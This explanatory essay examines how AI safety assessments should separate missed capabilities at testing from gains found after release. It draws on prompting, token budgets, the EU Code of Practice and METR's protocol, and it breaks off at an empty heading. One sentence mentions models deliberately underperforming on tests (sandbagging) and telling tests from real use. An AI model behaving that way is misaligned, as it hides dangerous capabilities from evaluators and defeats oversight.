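# Separating elicitation shortfall from post-release enhancement in AI capability assessments

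## Why a tested model can turn out more capable than its tests showed

AI developers test their most powerful models before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The scores can be too low. Sometimes the testers miss an ability the model already has, which is an elicitation shortfall (elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability during testing). Even when the testers miss nothing, people sometimes find a better way to use the model later, which is a post-release enhancement. A developer or regulator can add a safety allowance for each to the test score. Sizing the allowances requires deciding which gains count as shortfall and which as enhancement, and a well-known result from 2022 illustrates why that is hard.

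### The step-by-step prompt

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested a language model on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. When they simply asked for the answer, the model got 17.7% right. When they added "Let's think step by step" after each question, the model wrote out its working. A second prompt then fed that working back and asked for the final answer, and the score rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, another set of word problems, adding the same sentence raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

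The model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had announced as the latest version of GPT-3, on 15 March 2022 according to the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*. Kojima and colleagues ran their main tests in April and May without training the model further, so its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds) were the same when it scored 17.7% as when it scored 78.7%.

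There is a good case that the model had the ability all along, and Kojima and colleagues themselves write of capabilities "hidden inside" the models. The added sentence contains no arithmetic. When they tried sixteen additions on the same test, irrelevant ones such as "Abrakadabra!" did not help, while every addition that encouraged reasoning brought the score to at least 45.7%. One of these, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", reached 72.2%, and Reynolds and McDonell had published that wording in 2021, before the model's release. Small models gained little from the added sentence, which suggests that it drew on something only the large ones had learned.

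The case against saying the model had this ability "all along" starts with what a tester in March 2022 would probably have done. Reynolds and McDonell had not measured the effect of their wording, and the standard method was to show the model a few solved problems first. Eight of those, without working, brought text-davinci-002 only to 33.8%. A tester who stopped there would have followed normal practice but reported less than half the score that one more sentence in the prompt could get. Scores also kept rising after May. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automated search for better prompts, which found a longer wording that got 82.0% from the same model. If "all along" covers everything anyone ever gets from a fixed set of weights, it covers that prompt and prompts nobody has thought of yet, so no new way of prompting a model could ever count as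 an enhancement.

The two answers differ over which methods the tester should have had in hand. The scores that Kojima and colleagues report make it possible to work out how much turns on this, though the subtraction below is not theirs:

- If the tester may only ask directly, the model's best score at release was 17.7%, and the whole rise of 61 points is new.
- If the tester also has the wording from 2021, the best score was 72.2%. Then 54.5 of the 61 points were there for the taking and 6.5 are new.
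- If the tester also has solved examples with the working written out, a method that Jason Wei and colleagues had described before Kojima's group wrote, the best score was 93.0%. In that case the famous sentence adds nothing to what the model could reach. It just makes most of it far easier to reach.

So the question can't be answered until someone specifies which techniques, resources and date count. This specification is a *reference point*, and the best score a model can reach within it is the model's *attainable capability*.

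### Ways to get more out of the same model

Prompting is only one way to change what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, they train the model on enormous amounts of text and other data over weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and it changes the model's weights again.

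The other methods do not change the weights. A prompt is the input a user or program gives the model. A harness, often called scaffolding, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. Inference compute is the computing power the model uses while it works on a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

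These methods take little compute compared with pre-training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques applied after pre-training and estimates how much more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement. The estimate is more than five times as much for most techniques and more than twenty times for some. Any fine-tuning a technique needed typically took under 1% of the compute used in the original training. The individual figures are rough because the survey took its numbers from other people's papers. For step-by-step reasoning, the estimate is more than nine times as much, which Davidson and colleagues say is an overestimate.

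They call all of these techniques, including step-by-step prompting, "post-training enhancements". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a very similar list: better prompts, external tools, choosing the best of several answers, and harnesses. But AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* classes them as elicitation, which it describes as work to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. Which name fits depends on who uses the technique and when. The same harness is a means of elicitation when a tester uses it before release and an enhancement when a customer builds it a year later.

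### Scores, thresholds and allowances

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much a model could contribute to serious harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, defines a dangerous capability as the model's ability to help an adversary along a path to misuse. The definition leaves out whether harm follows, since that also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filters on the model's output.

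The test produces a *measured score*, which is what the model achieved with the assessors' own methods and budget. Developers compare this score with a threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will act, perhaps by adding safeguards or holding the model back.

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a provider's evaluation captures only what the provider's own prompts, harness and fine-tuning brought out, and that an outsider with a better harness or more compute can get more out of the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, likewise describes research to inform a "safety margin" for further enhancements.

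Suppose the danger threshold is 60 points and a model scores 45. Without an allowance, the model passes. With an allowance of 20 points, the developer treats the score as 65 and applies the safeguards. Lowering the threshold to 40 would have the same effect. An allowance that is too small lets a dangerous model pass, but one that is too large puts restrictions on models that don't need them.

### Shortfall and enhancement

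An elicitation shortfall is the gap between what the model could have scored at the time of the assessment and what it did score. The prompts or harness may have been poor, or the token budget too small. The model may also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

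A post-release enhancement is a rise in a released model's attainable capability that happens after the assessment and without training a new model from scratch. It can come from fine-tuning or from new prompts, tools or harnesses.

Inference compute complicates both definitions, and is probably where the ambiguity of 2022 matters most today. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. On five of these they set token budgets between ten and a thousand times the usual ones. For the other two, both on cybersecurity, they reused AISI's data from similar high-budget runs. They deliberately kept the methods simple: more tokens, summaries of earlier work when the model's context filled up, and repeated attempts at an answer. Scores rose substantially on the cybersecurity and mathematics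 tests and several others, so a low score at the usual budget may reflect the budget rather than the model. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of a larger token budget by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On cybersecurity tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so there may be no obvious point at which to stop increasing the budget.

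Whether the step from 40 minutes to 4 hours is a shortfall depends on which budgets the assessor counts. It looks like one because anyone willing to pay for 50 million tokens could have had it on the day of the test. But suppose that at release those tokens cost more than any plausible attacker would spend, and that a year later the price has fallen to a tenth. AISI points out that falling prices do bring expensive capabilities within reach. An assessor who counts only affordable budgets would then call the gain a post-release enhancement, even though the model and the number of tokens are the same.

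### What depends on the answer

The most direct effect is on the size of the total allowance. Assessors count a gain twice if they include it under both headings, and omit it if they assume under each heading that the other covers it.

Responsibility also depends on whether a method for revealing the ability existed when the model was tested. Testers could have done better if they missed an ability that known methods would have revealed, but it is unfair to blame them for not using a method that did not yet exist. One can still ask whether somebody should have expected such a method, since Davidson and colleagues predicted in 2023 that cheap enhancements would keep coming. Judging this afterwards requires a record of what the tests were supposed to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company half marks on this point because its policy lists prompt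 engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but offers no argument that the company's efforts equal those of a potential attacker.

The remedies also differ. A shortfall calls for better tests, with stronger harnesses, larger budgets and more skilled prompt writers. Repeating the original test later with the same methods will tend to give the same low score. An enhancement calls for a new test once the new method exists, since extra care in the first round would not have helped much. A second test is useful for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still restrict access. It may come too late to change anything if the model has open weights, which anyone can download and keep. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore asks providers to do elicitation testing before release wherever they will have no control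 afterwards.

### Stronger successor models

AI capability also grows because developers train new models, and this growth belongs in neither allowance. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a simulated attack against a well-secured company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The successes came from different models, so they are not evidence that anyone had under-tested GPT-5.6 Sol or found a better way to use it. A successor gets its own assessment, and an allowance on the old model's score would have to be very large to cover its successors too.

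The distinction is less clear than the example suggests. Developers often update a released model by fine-tuning it further without repeating pre-training, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Under the definition above, such an update is an enhancement, even if the company sells the result under a new version number.

Developers can also use a successor to make older models more capable. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger model's answers improves it about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. They note that this technique cannot improve the largest existing models, because it requires a stronger model. Once a stronger successor exists, developers can fine-tune the previous best model on its answers, and any resulting improvement is a post-release enhancement of the older model.

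A test budget that was large enough for one model can be too small for its successor. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can understate their capability by more than it understates that of older ones. In AISI's figures for current frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

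## How two allowances come to overlap or leave a gap

### The arithmetic

An assessor who adds two allowances to a test score is trying to estimate how capable the model could become by some later date. Call the measured score S, the attainable capability at the reference point A₀, and the attainable capability at the later date A₁. The shortfall is then A₀ − S and the enhancement is A₁ − A₀. Adding both to the score gives

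S + (A₀ − S) + (A₁ − A₀) = A₁

which is the figure the assessor wanted. (This bookkeeping does not come from a published source, but it needs nothing beyond subtraction.)

A₀ is added in one allowance and subtracted in the other, so the total doesn't depend on where the assessor puts the reference point. If the reference point allows testers many techniques and a large budget, the shortfall is larger and the enhancement is smaller by the same amount. A mistaken estimate of A₀ doesn't affect the total either, as long as the assessor uses the same figure in both allowances.

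That condition is easy to break. The testing team might estimate how much it missed while someone else forecasts progress from published results, and they may have different ideas of where the shortfall stops. Let E be the level of capability at which the shortfall allowance ends, and B the level at which the enhancement allowance begins. The total becomes

S + (E − S) + (A₁ − B) = A₁ + (E − B)

So the error is E − B, the distance between the end of one allowance and the beginning of the other. If E is higher than B, the allowances overlap, and both cover the stretch between those two points. If E is lower than B, there is a gap that neither allowance covers. The error contains neither S nor A₁, so neither more careful testing nor a better forecast will remove it.

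*Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, warns against the same mistake, which it calls "double-counting" (clause 4.3.10). If an effect already contributes to the scatter of the readings, a separate estimate of that effect should include only the part that does not contribute to the scatter.

### A model that scores four hours

On some scales, such as task length, gains multiply instead of adding. METR's example protocol for testing autonomous AI sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, and each level covers tasks four times as long as the level below. Going up one level multiplies the hours by four wherever the model starts, and going up half a level doubles them. Allowances on such a scale are easiest to state as factors. The total is then A₁ × (E ÷ B), so the error is a ratio.

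Suppose a model's assessment shows that it can manage tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours. It could have managed 6-hour tasks with the techniques and budget in the reference point. A year later, with better harnesses, it can manage 12-hour tasks. The correct factors are 1.5 for the shortfall and 2 for the enhancement, since 4 × 1.5 × 2 = 12.

Now suppose the testers estimate the shortfall from an older model that behaved in the same way, by comparing its original score with the best result anyone has got from it since. They get a factor of 3, which includes the effect of everything people discovered in the following year. A colleague then applies the factor of 2 for enhancement, bringing the total to 24 hours. The colleague has doubled 12 hours, which already includes enhancement, instead of the 6 hours that account for shortfall alone, so the estimate is twice what it should be.

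Or suppose the testers take "shortfall" to mean faults in the test itself, such as a broken tool or a task that crashed. Fixing those brings the model to 5 hours, a factor of 1.25, and the total is 10 hours. The step from 5 hours to 6 needed only a better prompt that people already knew about. Neither allowance covers that step, because the prompt was neither a fix to the test nor a new technique.

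Whether either mistake matters depends on the threshold. The table compares the totals with two invented thresholds, at 16 hours and at 11.

| What the shortfall allowance covers | Shortfall factor | Enhancement factor | Total | Threshold of 16 hours | Threshold of 11 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the reference point (6 hours) | 1.5 | 2 | 12 hours | Below | Above |
| Everything people discovered later (12 hours) | 3 | 2 | 24 hours | Above (wrong) | Above |
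| Bug fixes only (5 hours) | 1.25 | 2 | 10 hours | Below | Below (wrong) |

If the threshold is 16 hours, the overlap leads the developer to restrict a model that would have stayed below it. The gap leads the developer to release a model without the safeguards it needed if the threshold is 11 hours. The estimate also depends on the scale, because adding hours instead of multiplying factors would have given 4 + 8 + 6 = 18 hours for the same overlap, rather than 24.

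Real measurements of task length are much less precise than these numbers. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks of about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes most of the uncertainty to which tasks the test includes. The test had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. An unlucky choice of tasks can push an estimate up or down, though adding tasks reduces this error. All three totals in the table would fit inside an interval that wide, but checking the allowances for overlap is probably still worthwhile, because a double count pushes every estimate up and adding tasks doesn't correct it.

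### Where overlaps come from

The commonsense way to find out how much testers miss is to look back at an old model, as the testers in the example did. But the best score anyone has ever got from a model reflects both what the testers missed and what people invented afterwards. For the 2022 arithmetic test, for example, an automated search later found a better prompt. An assessor who includes the gain from that prompt in the shortfall is blaming the original testers for not having the search. If the assessor also adds an enhancement allowance based on how fast prompting improved that year, they count the gain twice. To avoid this, the assessor has to find out when each technique became available.

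Overlap can also come from the enhancement side, when B is too low. Researchers who publish a new technique usually compare it with a model that lacks it, and that model may lack other improvements too. Suppose that in the four-hour example someone tries the new harness on the bare model and reports a rise from 4 hours to 12, a factor of 3. Combined with a correct shortfall factor of 1.5, this gives 18 hours, enough to cross the 16-hour threshold, because the enhancement factor already includes the shortfall. If the testers also relied on hindsight, both factors would be 3 and the total would be 36 hours. Published gains can be inflated in this way. Davidson and colleagues say that one technique in their survey, fine-tuning a model on coding puzzles it wrote itself, would show a smaller improvement over a more competitive baseline.

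A subtler overlap arises when techniques do the same job. Davidson and colleagues suspect that stacking several techniques for one task yields much less than the product of their separate gains, although they found too few studies reporting both combined and separate gains to be sure. The step-by-step sentence from 2022, which added nothing once the model had worked examples, is an extreme case. An enhancement factor is correct only if it describes what the new technique adds to a model that already has everything in the reference point.

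Finally, the pass mark may include an allowance that the assessors have forgotten about. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and counted the evaluation threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. The company presented these low bars as a conservative approach that accounted for a safety buffer. Anyone who added a further allowance to the result without knowing what the low bars were for would risk covering the same gains twice.

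### Where gaps come from

The two allowances leave a gap when testers exclude a gain from the shortfall for one reason and forecasters exclude it from the enhancement for another, even if both reasons are sensible.

Cost is a common reason for a gap. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best one took about 200 times as much inference compute as producing a single answer. An agent harness called LATS took about 80 times as much as asking the model directly. A testing team might leave out methods like these because no plausible attacker would pay for them, while someone forecasting new techniques would leave them out because they already exist. If prices then fall, or the attacker turns out to be a government, neither allowance covers the gain.

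Secrecy can also leave a gap. Another laboratory may have a better harness or fine-tuning recipe that it hasn't published. The testers can't use it, so their estimate of the shortfall leaves it out. A forecaster who counts only methods invented after the assessment will also leave it out, because it already exists. Under METR's protocol, elicitation is good enough if "another team" could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. Taken literally, this test covers a rival's secret method, but testers can't run a method they don't have. Secret methods matter most when their owners can get the weights, through public download or theft. A forecaster can close this gap by counting a method from the day someone can first use it on the model, whenever it was invented.

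Mismatched dates can also leave a gap. If the testers freeze their methods in March and the forecasters start counting from the release in June, neither allowance covers the three months of progress in between.

The biggest source of gaps today may be the token budget. Giving a model more tokens is not a new technique, and the original test may have had no faults at its own budget. McFadyen and colleagues report that published evaluations typically allow 64,000 tokens per attempt for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 1 million for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. They raised these limits to 5 million and 10 million, and scores on both tests kept rising well past the usual limits. Neither an estimate of the shortfall "at the standard budget" nor an estimate of the enhancement "from new techniques" would include that rise.

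Feedback is another resource that both allowances can miss. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tests twice, once telling the model whether each answer was correct and once telling it only that the answer had been saved. Knowing the result helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a software engineering test, where the model could use it to guide further attempts. An attacker breaking into a computer system often finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. If testers withhold that information and forecasters look only at new methods, neither allowance covers the resulting difference in performance.

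For some tests, assessors can raise the token budget until scores level off and put the reference point there, but *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this works in general. Across four benchmarks, all four agent systems it covers kept improving from 100,000 tokens up to 100 million, though the gain from each further increase eventually shrank. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even where a score does level off, the cause may be a time limit or a cap on the number of turns, in which case a different setup would have got more out of the same tokens.

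A standard factor for budgets won't work either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to calculate what each model would have scored if stopped after spending $0.80. Without the cap, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18.8 percentage points higher and DeepSeek v4 Flash 10.3 points higher. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had finished most of the exercises it could solve before reaching the cap. On a test of defensive security work, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. A budget allowance based on GPT-5.5 would therefore be far too small for Claude Opus 4.8, while one based on Claude Opus 4.8 would restrict GPT-5.5 for gains it doesn't have.

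One reason someone has to choose the budget is that a language model gives at least a tiny probability to a vast range of outputs, so with unlimited attempts it could in theory produce answers that no user would ever see in practice. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore define a model's reach by what it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and compute. Some behaviours appear in almost every answer, and others only among many samples. Li and Liu developed the idea to describe what further training does to a model, but it applies equally to A₀. A₀ is undefined until someone states the budget, and two teams that each assume a "reasonable" budget will probably choose different ones.

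### Separate allowances can still be correlated

The two allowances can still be correlated after every overlap and gap has been removed. A model that responds unusually well to good harnesses will tend to have a large shortfall if the testers used a poor harness, and a large enhancement once customers build better ones. These are separate, real gains, so counting both is not a double count, but the correlation makes a very large total more likely. Suppose each allowance has a one in ten chance of being too small. If the two are independent, both will be too small in about one in a hundred assessments, but if they are always too small together, it will happen in one in ten. JCGM gives an example with ten resistors connected in series, all calibrated against one standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Treating the ten as independent gives a combined uncertainty of 0.32 ohms, but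 the correct figure is 1 ohm because any error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction. Assessors who size both allowances from the same few past models should expect the errors in the two allowances to be correlated too.

### Is an overlap just harmless caution?

One could accept all of this and still not worry about overlaps, because missing a dangerous model could be disastrous, while restricting a harmless one wastes money and causes inconvenience. Test scores are also lower bounds, so if the total has to be wrong, too high is better than too low. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers err on the side of caution, and METR's protocol recommends very conservative thresholds for a first evaluation, because the results are uncertain and a developer can pause to gather more information.

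This is a good argument for a large allowance. It is a much weaker argument for reaching one by counting the same gain twice.

One problem with overlapping allowances is that they lead developers to restrict models unnecessarily. In the four-hour example, the correct factors multiply the score by 3 and the overlapping ones multiply it by 6. With a threshold of 16 hours, the developer should restrict models that score above 5 hours 20 minutes. The overlap lowers that to 2 hours 40 minutes, and every model in between faces restrictions that the developer's own threshold doesn't call for. If those models are good at finding security flaws, the people who lose access include those who wanted to fix flaws in their own software. The harm depends on what the developer does when a model crosses the threshold. METR suggests that the right response will often be to pause and run better tests, rather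 than to take expensive measures against risks that might not exist. A false alarm does fairly little harm if it leads only to an extra round of testing, but it does more if the developer withholds the model for a year.

People who calibrate instruments have already had this argument. JCGM describes an older practice of reporting deliberately large, "safe" uncertainties, and objects that it can lead people to buy needlessly expensive instruments or throw away good products. The parallel is limited because JCGM distinguishes evaluating an uncertainty from setting a safety limit, which has good reason to err on the side of caution. But JCGM does allow users to multiply an uncertainty by a factor of their own, provided that they start from a realistic estimate, state the factor, and can easily reverse it.

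The same approach works for allowances. An assessor who wants to be twice as careful can calculate 4 × 1.5 × 2 = 12 hours and then multiply by a stated caution factor of 2. The result is 24 hours, the same as the double count gave, but a regulator can see the extra 2, ask what it is for, and argue for a different number. METR did something similar when it offered a one-hour horizon as a level below which substantial risk seemed unlikely and labelled it a "very conservative" bound.

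A stated factor also provides the same degree of caution each time, whereas the size of an overlap depends on how much people happened to discover about the old models the assessors looked at. For a new kind of model with little history, there may be hardly any overlap, although extra caution would be most useful there. An overlap can also hide a gap. Suppose a double count inflates the total by a factor of 1.5, and the assessors have also forgotten a gain of 1.5 from larger budgets. The total comes out right, so nobody looks into it. If the next model gains a factor of 3 from larger budgets and the double count stays the same, the total will be half what it should be.

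*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which covers the published safety policies of twelve companies, reports that some commitments have become weaker from one version to the next without a clear justification. It adds that without change logs and reasons, outside observers can't easily distinguish a legitimate revision from a retreat. A hidden overlap makes this harder, because a developer that discovers one has good reason to cut its combined factor from 6 to 3, but to outsiders this will look just like halving the safety margin to get a product out.

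## What current rules and company policies ask for

Published safety policies rarely state where one allowance stops and the other starts, so a reader has to work it out from the wording. Four questions usually settle it:

1. How thorough must the testing be? The answer fixes where the shortfall allowance ends, which is E in the formula above. Testers who must match what an attacker could do today have a lower end point than testers who must find everything anyone will ever get from the model.
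2. Which later improvements must the company allow for, and starting from what? This fixes B, where the enhancement allowance begins.
3. How long does the enhancement allowance have to last? It could run until the next test, for a fixed number of months, or for as long as people use the model.
4. Does the score already contain some of these gains? Testers sometimes credit a model with improvements that nobody has made yet, and anyone who adds an allowance afterwards needs to know that.

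A policy permits an overlap if a company can follow it while counting the same gain under both of the first two questions. It permits a gap if the company can follow it while counting a gain under neither. Some policies permit either, depending on how the company reads them.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from them. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's web page for it, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules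 on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

In September 2026 the official page still carried the text of 10 July 2025. The European Commission has said its AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Signatories and the AI Office discussed the chapter in July 2026, but CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* mentions only monitoring after release and what companies may do when a competitor releases something unsafe, not safety margins.

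Under Measure 4.1, a company must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, normally as levels of capability, and include a safety margin when it applies them. The measure separately lists two things the margin must take into account. One is changes in the sources of risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The other is the limits of the assessment itself, for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations".

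The Code asks for a single margin, though, and gives no method for dividing it between elicitation shortfall and post-release enhancement. A company could avoid dividing it by estimating directly how capable the model might become and subtracting the measured score. A company that estimates the two parts separately has to work out from the rest of the Code where one ends and the other begins.

The start of the enhancement allowance seems clear, since the Code counts improvements "after the time of assessment", but the end of the shortfall allowance is much less clear. The glossary defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, so that testers can measure the full range that "can likely be attained", but it doesn't specify by whom or by when. This could mean what somebody could get from the model on the day of the test or, more broadly, what somebody will probably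 get from it at some point, including through everything people discover after release. Under the broader reading, "under-elicitation" already includes the later improvements that the margin must also cover.

Appendix 3.2 supports the narrow reading, up to a point. It requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, and this suggests methods that already exist. Testers must also do two specific things:

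- They must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment.
- They must match the way people are expected to use it, including the harnesses and tools in any product that is "planned or considered for the model".

The second requirement also covers tools that a company plans to release after the test. Suppose a company plans to launch a coding product in three months with a better harness than anything its customers have now. Under Appendix 3.2, the testers should give the model an equivalent harness, so the score already includes the gain. But when the product launches, the company could also describe the gain as a capability improvement after the assessment. If it based the part of the margin meant for such improvements on how much earlier products improved on the bare model, it has counted the harness twice.

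Tools and computing power raise the same problem, because Samwald and colleagues list them under both headings. Appendix 1.3 includes access to tools and computational power among possible sources of risk, and changes in them belong to the enhancement part of the margin. Appendix 3.2 counts adjusting tools and inference compute as elicitation, so a test that omits these adjustments has a shortfall. A larger token budget could therefore belong to either part of the margin.

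An overlap would probably arise most directly from another of the Code's examples. Alongside under-elicitation, Measure 4.1 lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things the margin should reflect. A company that checks this by comparing old scores with the best results anyone has since achieved will repeat the testers' mistake in the four-hour example.

### Two ways to satisfy the Code and get the wrong total

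Here is how that could work with the same invented model, which scored 4 hours, could have scored 6 at the time, and reached 12 a year later.

The first company takes the broad reading of "can likely be attained". It looks up similar past assessments and finds that models eventually managed tasks three times as long as those they completed in testing, so it records a factor of 3 for under-elicitation. Measure 4.1 also mentions improvements after the assessment, so the company multiplies by another 2 for those, which gives 24 hours. It can point to a phrase in the Code for each factor.

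The second company takes the narrow reading. It matches the attackers in its scenario and correctly gets 6 hours. It considers only its own plans for later improvements, because Measure 7.3 requires it to describe the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. It has no such plans, so it adds nothing. Customers then build harnesses that double the figure to 12 hours, which leaves the company's total at half what it should be. This company can also say that it took both sources into account.

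The AI Office would have good grounds to reject the second company's argument. The Code's recitals call for assessments to include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the other software that people may build the model into and the computing resources available when it runs. They also call for interpreting the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. An official would find it harder to object to the first company on these grounds, because its total errs towards caution. The recitals also call for assessments to be proportionate to the risk, but that is a weaker basis for objecting that a company's margin is too big.

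Even a careful company has to choose which attackers to match, and this choice can change E a lot. For theft of a model's weights, the Code precisely describes one kind of attacker, an outside group without state backing that is roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to 1 million euros. It has no comparable description of the people whose elicitation the testers must match. One company might assume a lone hobbyist and another a criminal group with a large token budget, and their shortfalls would differ even if the models were identical. The Code does give some guidance on the testers' own resources, suggesting at least 20 business days for most evaluations and calling for enough computing power for long runs and repeats.

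The margin's third component, which covers safeguards that people circumvent, can also overlap with the shortfall. A model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly on a dangerous-capability test. If the testers leave the refusals in and add an allowance for under-elicitation, and someone else adds one for users getting around the refusals, both allowances correct the same low score. Appendix 3.4 largely avoids this double counting by calling for access to the model version with the fewest safety measures.

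It is also unclear how long the enhancement part of the margin must last, because Measure 4.1 sets no period. The description of future development under Measure 7.3 covers six months, and a separate review of the company's whole safety framework looks 12 months ahead. Measure 7.6 requires updated reports in some circumstances, which limits how long a margin can go unexamined. If capability doubles every year, an allowance for six months is a factor of about 1.4 and an allowance for two years is a factor of 4.

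The AI Office has a good chance of catching these errors if it looks for them. The report a company submits must detail its safety margins, how it elicited the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. An official can ask which gains each part of the margin covers. Outsiders get at most a summary, and companies may remove sensitive material from it.

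Outsiders also tend to check the two requirements separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what companies reported about their tests. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in the cybersecurity tests and scoring that allows the model five attempts in some of the weapons tests. These details help to show how hard the testers tried, but not what the company assumed about later gains. METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based on the Code, likewise lists state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins" as separate items, so a company could satisfy both without comparing them.

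### METR's two-step adjustment

In the elicitation guidelines that came with its 2024 protocol, METR describes the aim as a score for what the model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". In the terms used here, the measured score already includes some enhancement. The protocol is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how an overlap can arise even when the people writing the rules have thought carefully about both problems.

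METR wanted to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without making testers do all of that work. The testers do some of it by giving the model basic fine-tuning and the best available harness, with at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way of handling long tasks. They then examine the model's failures. If a failure looks easy to fix, they may count the attempt as a success without making the fix.

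The developer makes a second adjustment before comparing the score with a danger threshold, estimating what the model could do if it "had n months of elicitation effort applied". METR leaves the number of months open because the right number depends on the decision being made. For instance, a company that plans to publish the weights should consider what further fine-tuning other people might do.

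The two steps can be read as distinct, with the first covering fixes that a competent team could make quickly with what it already knows, and the second covering longer efforts and progress in the field. METR's answer to a question about how much elicitation is enough fits this reading. If a developer's team can't get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But METR cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress may make large gains easier later. The missed trick is a remaining shortfall and the general progress is enhancement, so the later adjustment is still needed.

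But the same case appears in both steps. The guidelines justify including enhancement in the score partly because other people might fine-tune a model after its weights are published or stolen. The protocol then gives fine-tuning after publication as a reason to adjust the score. The word "additional" in the second passage suggests that METR meant only what the score didn't already include. Neither document explains how to determine that amount.

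The estimate depends on when the n months start. Suppose each month of work multiplies the length of task a model can manage by 1.1 (an invented figure, and later months would probably bring smaller gains). The testers work for one month and give credit for fixes that would have taken two more, so the score represents three months of work. If the company wants to know what an attacker could achieve in six months total, three months remain, so the correct factor is 1.1³, or about 1.33. Applying all six months gives 1.1⁶, or about 1.77, which makes the estimate a third too high. If the company instead wants to allow for six months beyond what the score represents, 1.77 is correct. The two steps are therefore distinct only if someone records how many months of work the score already represents.

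METR also suggests basing the adjustment on its rough estimates of elicitation gaps, which came from an experiment on GPT-4. That makes it even more important to know whether the new score has already closed the gap found in that experiment.

The adjustment also covers growth from training a larger model. That is reasonable in METR's protocol, because a developer can use the protocol to decide whether to scale up. But a company that borrows the adjustment to decide whether to release an existing model should remove that part, since a successor's gains are neither elicitation shortfall nor post-release enhancement of the existing model.

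METR included a way to notice when this has gone wrong. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and separately that any safety margin is large enough to cover further elicitation, scale and time. METR suggests checking these declarations later by asking another team to improve the score and by comparing the projection with what models achieve. These checks would reveal a badly wrong total, but not necessarily which step caused the error. METR called its recommendations informed guesses, and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them.

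### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

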